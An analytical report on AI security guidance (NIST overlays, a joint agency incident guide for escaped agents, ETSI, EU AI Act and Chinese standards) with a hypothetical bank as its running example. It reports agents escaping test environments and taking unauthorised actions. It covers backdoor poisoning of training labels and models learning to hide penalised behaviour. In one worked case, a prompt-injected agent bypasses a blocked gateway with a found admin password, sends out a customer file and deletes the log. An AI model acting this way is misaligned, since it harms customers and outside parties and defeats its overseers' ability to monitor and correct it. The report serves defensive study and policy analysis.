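On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of September's executive order on terminology. The project's five use cases did not change. NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both names. The NIST centre that tested agent hijacking was also renamed, from CAISI to CAISSI. The new abbreviation "SI" clashes with the control catalogue, where it already stood for System and Information Integrity. For example, SI-04 is the control on system monitoring and applies to ordinary servers as much as to AI.

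NIST (2026) planned to publish an overview and the overlay for predictive AI as drafts for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). It hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October the project page listed no public draft of any overlay. The most detailed text there was the annotated outline for predictive AI that NIST had prepared for a workshop in January.

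To make the outline, NIST matched attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, worked out which controls an organisation should already have, and adapted the selection to the use case. It assumes that a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, the "moderate" level in FIPS 199, and that the organisation already applies the standard controls for that level. This assumption lets the overlay concentrate on what is different about AI, but it may be optimistic, because few of the organisations with AI breaches in IBM's 2025 study had proper access controls for AI. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives.

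NIST illustrates the overlay with a business that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and another that screens job applicants' CVs. The second business updates its model after interviews and hires. Its situation is similar to the bank's because strangers write CVs that may become training data, although they don't choose the labels.

The outline works through 11 controls and names 48 more that NIST might include. Six of the 11 go beyond the standard set for moderate systems. NIST only adds explanation to the catalogue's wording for ten of the 11. For the other, RA-05, it also suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. The outline covers training, deployment and maintenance, but none of the 59 controls deals specifically with disposing of a model, so the bank would have to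 rely on its existing general controls for that.

### From a poisoned dataset to a control

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its fraud classifier on labelled payments it buys from an outside firm. Before delivery, one of the firm's employees plants the same backdoor as in the earlier example by relabelling thefts at one small shop as legitimate.

In NIST's taxonomy, this attack is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), and the shop is the trigger. The attacker uses control of the training data to attack the integrity of a predictive system at the training stage.

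In the Profile, outcome GV.OC-05 calls for an organisation to understand and communicate which outside services and capabilities it depends on. Megas and colleagues give it top priority in the Secure column and list five related controls from the catalogue, including SA-09 on external services and SR-05 on purchasing methods. Outcome GV.RM-03 covers the place of cybersecurity in an organisation's overall risk management. For this outcome, Megas and colleagues advise reporting how well safeguards such as data provenance tracking work, but the advice appears only in the Defend column.

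The January outline then links taxonomy entries to controls, and the result depends on the exact type of poisoning.

| What the false labels do | Taxonomy entry | Worked-out controls that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin the classifier's overall performance | Availability poisoning, .013 | AC-06 (least privilege), SA-11(02) (threat modelling) |
| Get one account's payments approved | Targeted poisoning, .024 | CM-02 (baseline configuration), RA-05 (vulnerability scanning) |
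| Get any payment at the shop approved | Backdoor poisoning, .023 | None |

The same people can edit the labels in all three cases, so the differences have little practical justification. The bank could still find SA-11(02) through .05, the general category for supply chain attacks. The worked examples currently list nothing under .023, but NIST says its list of controls is incomplete, and a later draft may well fill the gap.

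Under AC-06, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and limiting it to particular datasets. Under CM-02, the bank would record its data and pipeline settings as part of an approved configuration, so that later changes stand out. Both controls would help against a thief inside the bank, but they wouldn't reveal labels that were already false when the data arrived. SR-04, on provenance, and SI-10(05), on accepting inputs only from trusted sources, look most relevant to that problem, but both are among the 48 controls that NIST has named without yet explaining how to apply them to AI.

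The chain helps the bank turn a vague worry about poisoned data into named safeguards that it can assign to staff, write into the supplier's contract and show to an auditor. But the bank could apply all these controls correctly and still train on poisoned data, because an auditor would check who can edit the labels but not whether they are true.

SA-15(01), on quality metrics, comes closest to a test of success. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails their own metrics, and it suggests measuring the reliability of the training data, but it leaves the choice of metric and pass mark to the organisation. An obvious choice could let poisoned data through. Suppose the firm delivers 100,000 labelled payments. The employee has falsified 250 of the labels, and another 1,000 are honest mistakes. The bank rechecks 1,000 payments at random and accepts the data if no more than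 20 labels are wrong. It will find about 10 honest mistakes and two or three false labels, and accept the delivery. Comparing error rates between shops would work better, but the bank would have to think of grouping the payments by shop and recheck enough from each.

Until the overlays are available, a bank can consult MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, which recommends SP 800-53 controls for threats to AI and discusses the risk that remains after applying them.

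### Ten practices for incidents with agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that several leading AI companies had said over the summer that their models escaped from test environments. The agencies wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit companies that use such agents. The table is based on the summary in National Law Review.

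| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and apply technical controls | Let agents reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and management ready | Hold drills, and start a run only when leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
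| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Save weights, checkpoints and rejected tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Limit or shut down the activity | Pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Give their investigators timelines and transcripts |
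| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Inform the public where appropriate | Publish details as early as feasible |

Much of this is ordinary incident response, but some of it applies only if the agent may work against its own safeguards. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. If one model monitors another, operators should treat any text the monitor reads as a possible attack on it. Investigators should check key facts with people and with models from a different family, since a model related to the agent might share its faults. Operators should also watch for agents copying model weights or running a model where nobody can see it.

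Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training. If developers penalise the actions they caught, the model may learn to hide them. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. National Law Review's summary gives no method for doing this.

### What counts as an SI control incident

The document introduces the term "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep people in charge. The agencies call an event a "near-miss" if it stopped short of that but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

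National Law Review contrasts a control incident with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system or its data. A control incident starts with the AI itself, and the harm need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. The definition could therefore cover the bank's agent that was asked to close one dispute and closed 400, an accident for which the taxonomy has no entry. The bank would have to show that closing the other 399 broke a limit it had set, even if only implicitly.

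"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies therefore do not count it as a control incident when an agent obeys a prompt injection or a model responds to a deliberately planted backdoor, because in both cases the system is following an adversary's instructions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, had made a similar distinction. The slides classify prompt injection and data poisoning as cybersecurity incidents, in which AI is the object of an attack, and separate these from harm caused by misuse or malfunction.

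The separation makes sense because the remedies differ. If a stranger's email hijacked the assistant, the bank should remove the email, find out who else received it and restrict what incoming mail can trigger. If the assistant acted without any such prompting, the developer has to look for the cause in the model's training or in how the bank set the task.

### A case on the boundary

Suppose the bank is testing an agent in a closed environment, using real letters. One letter contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's file to an outside address. The agent tries, and the gateway blocks it. Although the letter mentions neither a password nor the log, the agent then finds an administrator's password in a settings file, uses it to open another route, sends the file and deletes the log entry.

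The stranger instructed the agent to send the file, but nobody instructed it to use the password or delete the log. Because the definition applies to actions, the bank appears to have both a cybersecurity incident and an SI control incident. It is more sensible to judge the agent's means separately from the goal the stranger set. Otherwise, an agent that broke into a server to finish its operator's task would also be following instructions, and the definition would exclude much of what the agencies wrote it for. If the letter had told the agent to look for a password and cover its tracks, the same actions would all have been instructed.

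The bank can't make this distinction until it finds the letter. A backdoor would be even harder to classify, because its effects may look uninstructed until someone finds the trigger. Investigators should therefore keep evidence for both explanations and treat their first classification as provisional.

The label also affects which agencies learn of the case. Some organisations have a legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, while reporting control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary. If companies report mixed cases only as cyberattacks, the government will underestimate how often agents exceed their instructions.

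### The outside victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the document for addressing only the organisations that run the agents. He counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists, which include Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

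The criticism is partly right. Practice 8 does tell developers to notify the parties they affected, including those whose systems were only used to reach another target. But the victims get no guidance of their own, and notice can come too late to be useful. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies. A victim that deletes its logs after 90 days would have six days to save the relevant records if warned on day 84, and would already have deleted them if warned after four months.

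He also objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The operator should revoke the credentials it controls, but only the victim can revoke those the victim issued. His company has a commercial interest in this advice. The agencies' document does refer to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov.

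He is less convincing when he calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. To the victim, a break-in by someone else's agent is an ordinary intrusion, whatever caused it, and existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents already applies. The victim needs quick notice and its own logs far more than the right label for the agent's behaviour.

### Revising the incident guide

NIST also plans to update SP 800-61 for AI. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The poisoned labels would belong in Part A and the 400 closed disputes in Part B. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

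The plan comes from IR 8621, NIST's report on its workshop of 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. They discussed several limits of ordinary incident response. Tools that watch networks, computers and user accounts may not show a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. According to ExecutiveGov, disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services, so responders may have to withdraw its permissions instead. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can give different answers to similar inputs. An automated attack or a failing agent may move faster than people can respond.

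These are practitioners' opinions, so they don't show how often incident response fails for any of these reasons. But they fit the bank's situation. If its assistant leaked a customer's file, the bank would have the letter and the email logs, while the model's supplier might have the only detailed record of what the model did. Participants wanted contracts to cover incident notice, access to evidence and audit rights.

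They also recognised that investigators want complete records of prompts, outputs and tool use, but that those records may contain sensitive information. NIST has not resolved this conflict. The October practices add to the pressure to keep more, including weights and rejected tool calls. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this pressure with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. For the bank, that means deciding in advance how long to keep customers' conversations, who may read them, and which records staff must stop deleting once an investigation begins.

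## Guidance, standards and law from other bodies

NIST's guidance is voluntary for the bank unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding. Other governments and standards bodies have written on the same subject, and a bank with customers in Europe or Asia needs to know which of their texts it must follow.

### Four degrees of force

Advice is weaker than standards or law, because usually nobody checks whether an organization follows a security agency's recommendations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes itself in its slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, as part of the government but neither a policy department nor a regulator.

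A voluntary standard contains numbered requirements, and the word "shall" marks what a company must do if it claims to conform. No company has to make that claim, but if one does, an assessor can check it. A customer can also write the standard into a contract, which makes it binding between the customer and the company.

The European Commission can request a European standard to support a law and then publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company can comply in another way, but it must show that its method is good enough.

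Binding law applies whether or not the company has agreed to it, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such guidance could also help establish legal duties of care. If the bank's assistant leaked a customer's file, the customer's lawyer could cite the agencies' advice as evidence of what a careful bank would have done.

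### Advice from security agencies

CISA and the NCSC released *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the first widely endorsed text, on 26 November 2023 (CISA, 2023). Twenty-three organisations endorsed it, including agencies from Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They mention decommissioning only briefly, in a paragraph on engineering shortcuts.

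It recommends that developers compute and share cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. This would reveal a file swapped afterwards, but not a backdoor planted earlier. The agencies also want suppliers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, because those customers usually can't see enough to judge the risk themselves.

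NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written jointly by American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, follows six stages from planning to operation. The agencies recommend keeping training data in a signed database that only accepts additions, so that nobody can quietly change an old record. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. The agencies also tell organisations to wipe drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

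Two of their other suggestions don't work well against backdoors. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. The agencies recommend this only when there are few poisoned examples, but Souly's results, published five months later, suggest that it may not help even then. The other is a rule of thumb that gradual changes in performance suggest data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. This rule would miss slow attacks and well-made backdoors.

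The third text, Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), deals with agents. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) the next day. In it, six agencies from five countries give more than 100 recommendations on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but it has no section on retiring them. Many of the recommendations are specific. For example, the operator should hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it, and people rather than the agent should decide which actions need approval.

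The agencies' main recommendation is much stricter, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Read literally, this would stop the bank from letting its assistant freeze cards or read customers' letters. Yet the agencies also recommend requiring several agents' agreement and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. This advice is mainly useful to organisations that already use agents for riskier tasks, and the agencies probably expect many to do so. They are cautious because, they write, the limits of current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

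### From the UK Code to a European standard

The UK's technology department published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The code added a fifth phase, secure end of life, to the four in the 2023 guidelines. The government acknowledged that international frameworks define the AI life cycle differently.

The government meant the code to become a standard and planned to submit it, along with a guide containing examples of compliance, to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) (Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, 2025). ETSI published its version in April 2025 as TS 104 223, with 13 principles that break down into 72 trackable ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*). After a vote by national standards bodies, ETSI adopted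 it as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data. The bank fine-tunes its own assistant, so it has the duties of both a developer and an operator. As a developer, it has to release hashes for any model components it gives to others. As an operator, it has to write down its reasons if it uses a poorly documented model, and tell users before it changes the model.

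Nine of the 13 principles concern design and development, and only one concerns end of life. One of its two provisions requires a company that decommissions a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". It doesn't mention the weights, although the principle's title covers the disposal of models. The other provision requires a company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or training data to dispose of these assets securely. A company can hardly dispose of a model it is sharing, so the provision presumably means that the company should delete copies nobody needs any more. Neither provision mentions credentials or the model's public name, which attackers can also exploit.

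The October 2026 practices on incidents gave no guidance specifically for outside victims. ETSI goes further by recommending that developers and operators help "affected entities" during and after an incident. It also recommends that they agree the process in contracts with users, but an outside victim like Hugging Face would have no such contract.

A bank that follows the European standard EN 304 223 may find the EU's legal duties easier to meet, but it would not gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator would not have to presume it had met them. Estonia's standards body, EVS, made EN 304 223 a national standard on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

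### The international standard

ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards organisations, covers security threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. It was still a draft in 2025. It contains guidance but no requirements, so a company couldn't be certified as meeting it.

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that an assessor found the required management processes in place. A certified company could still run a model with a backdoor, because the assessor examines how the company manages risk and does not attack its models.

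### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main security requirement, Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, with an explicit exception for those that detect financial fraud. The bank's loan classifier would therefore have to meet Article 15, but its fraud classifier would not, even though thieves have more reason to attack it.

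Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, though inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could include it. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

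These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the delay does not affect. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) adds detail to this duty. Companies that sign it undertake to protect a model's weights until they have either published or securely deleted them. Signing gives a provider a way to demonstrate compliance,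 but only a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal would give it a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies working on most of the Act's technical standards, have been drafting one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), reviews existing ways of assessing AI. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* lists a project in which ETSI compared the Act's requirements with its own work to find gaps. In January 2026, ETSI announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing of systems that change over time. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes it as intended to support compliance with the Act. Continuous auditing would suit the bank's monthly retraining, because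 a regulator could learn little about July's classifier from a certificate issued for January's.

### China and Singapore

China combines a binding regulation with a voluntary standard. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued more detailed requirements in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Although the standard is voluntary, companies rely on these requirements for the security assessments that regulators expect.

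TC260's standard sets numerical thresholds, which the Western texts lack. A developer should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of the source's data is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. These tests are mainly meant to find forbidden content, including political content, and much of the standard concerns what a model may output. The standard also covers some ordinary security, such as separating the computers used for training from those that run the service.

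Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which had joined the 2023 guidelines, published its own *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. They are voluntary and cover five stages, from planning to end of life. At the last stage, the agency advises companies to dispose properly of both data and models. The UK added an end-of-life stage to its code three months later.

| Text | Date | Stages covered | Retirement | Force |
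|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | November 2023 | Design to operation | In passing | Advice |
| Singapore's guidelines | October 2024 | Planning to end of life | Its own stage | Advice |
| Joint guidance on data | May 2025 | Planning to operation | Wiping drives | Advice |
| Joint guidance on agents | April 2026 | Design to operation | No section | Advice |
| UK Code | January 2025 | Design to end of life | Its own phase | Voluntary code |
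| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Design to end of life | Two provisions | Voluntary standard |
| China's GB/T 45654 | In effect November 2025 | Data collection to operation | No separate stage | Voluntary standard supporting binding rules |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Whole life cycle, in general terms | Not named | Law, for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applied from August 2025 | The model and its infrastructure | Detail in the EU's code | Law, for the largest models |

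### Could an auditor test for poisoning?

Most of these texts deal with poisoned data in some way, so poisoning is a good test case for what an auditor could check. The broadest requirement, from ETSI, is hardly testable. Developers and operators must ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI doesn't specify which attacks or how often a system may fail. No current system would pass if it had to withstand every attack without ever failing. ETSI itself warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after a company has applied its controls.

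One of ETSI's narrower requirements is easy to check. Because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, they must document where public training data came from and how they obtained and used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection. An auditor could pick 100 documents from the training set and ask for these details. If a researcher later reported that a website had served poisoned pages in March, the developer could find out whether it had collected any. But complete records would not prevent a developer from training on 250 poisoned documents.

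China's sampling rule produces a number that is not suited to detecting data poisoning. The largest model in Souly's experiments trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. A random sample of 4,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Since the rule allows 160 of the 4,000 items to fail, finding one poisoned document would not by itself have made the data fail.

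The joint guidance on data suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it honestly after little checking. The guidance acknowledges that filtering out poisoned data at web scale is still a "best-effort endeavor" and that it cannot yet prescribe precise methods. It encourages suppliers to describe their filters and provide test results showing that they work.

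An auditor could produce such results by planting poisoned data. At the bank, she could mislabel the thefts at one shop in a copy of the data, give the copy to the team that prepares the monthly retraining, and see whether anyone noticed before launch. Retraining the bank's small classifier takes little computing power, so she could repeat the test with different shops and numbers of false labels. For a language model, she would test only the filter, because retraining the model each time would take too much computation.

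Suppose a tester puts 250 poisoned documents through a developer's filter and it catches them all. The true miss rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An attacker who got 25,000 such documents into the developer's crawl could then expect up to 300 to reach training, more than the 250 that worked in Souly's tests. The result also applies only to the kinds of poison the tester tried, and an attacker who knew the filter would write a different kind.

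An auditor can therefore test whether a company keeps records and catches particular attacks, but can't certify that its data is clean. ETSI's guide to assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Any such guide would be better with a test of whether the company detects poisoned data planted in its dataset, provided the auditor chooses the poison and the company doesn't know it in advance.

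### Many texts or one

A company that works in several countries has to reconcile texts that divide the life cycle into four, five or six stages and name the parties differently. The bank is a "developer" and "system operator" in ETSI's terms, and could be a "provider", a "deployer" or both under the AI Act, depending on the system. Matching one list to another leaves staff less time for security work such as revoking old keys. A single standard would also let suppliers answer one set of questions instead of a different questionnaire from every customer.

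The duplication is less serious than it seems, because several of the texts are versions of the same one. EN 304 223 grew out of the UK Code and the 2023 guidelines, and many of its principles have direct counterparts in them. A bank that meets the European standard will have done most of what the earlier two recommend. The agreement between the texts is weak evidence that the advice is right, because largely the same agencies repeated it.

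The best argument for separate texts is speed. ETSI's standard was adopted more than ten months after the UK Code and does not discuss agents by name. For threat modelling, it refers readers to an edition of NIST's taxonomy that NIST had replaced nine months earlier. The agencies could publish a separate document on agents without reopening the whole standard. Separate texts also make errors easier to correct. If a single worldwide standard had made the suggestion to outnumber poisoned data with clean data a requirement, companies might have had to keep following it after Souly's results.

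One shared standard makes sense for work that changes slowly, such as keeping an inventory, publishing hashes, recording where data came from and deleting old copies. Advice on agents and on particular attacks should stay separate and be dated so readers can tell when it is stale. The bank can do this now by keeping one list of its own controls, based on EN 304 223, and noting beside each control which other texts it satisfies.

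### Evidence of adoption

Like Estonia, Slovenia has adopted the European standard. It published the standard in January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). National bodies have to adopt European standards and withdraw any national standards that conflict with them, in this case by 30 September 2026, so their adoption doesn't show that any company has changed its practices.

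Companies' commitments are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature shows what a company has promised, and the companies that signed had a legal reason to do so.

There is much less evidence that the guidelines have had an effect. NCSC's *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI system development* asked organisations how they had put the 2023 guidelines into practice, but the agency does not appear to have published a systematic account of the answers. IBM's surveys found that most companies with AI breaches in 2025 and 2026 still lacked basic access controls, which the guidelines had recommended in 2023. However, IBM did not ask which companies had followed the guidelines, so those that did may have fared better. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI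 contributed to the 2023 guidelines, and all three later disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, a problem the guidelines barely cover.

To measure a document's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and did not follow it, or the same companies before and after a legal requirement took effect. The EU's delay makes the second comparison possible. Researchers have until December 2027 to measure how often lenders' credit-scoring teams miss poisoned data planted as a test, and they could repeat the test once Article 15 applies.
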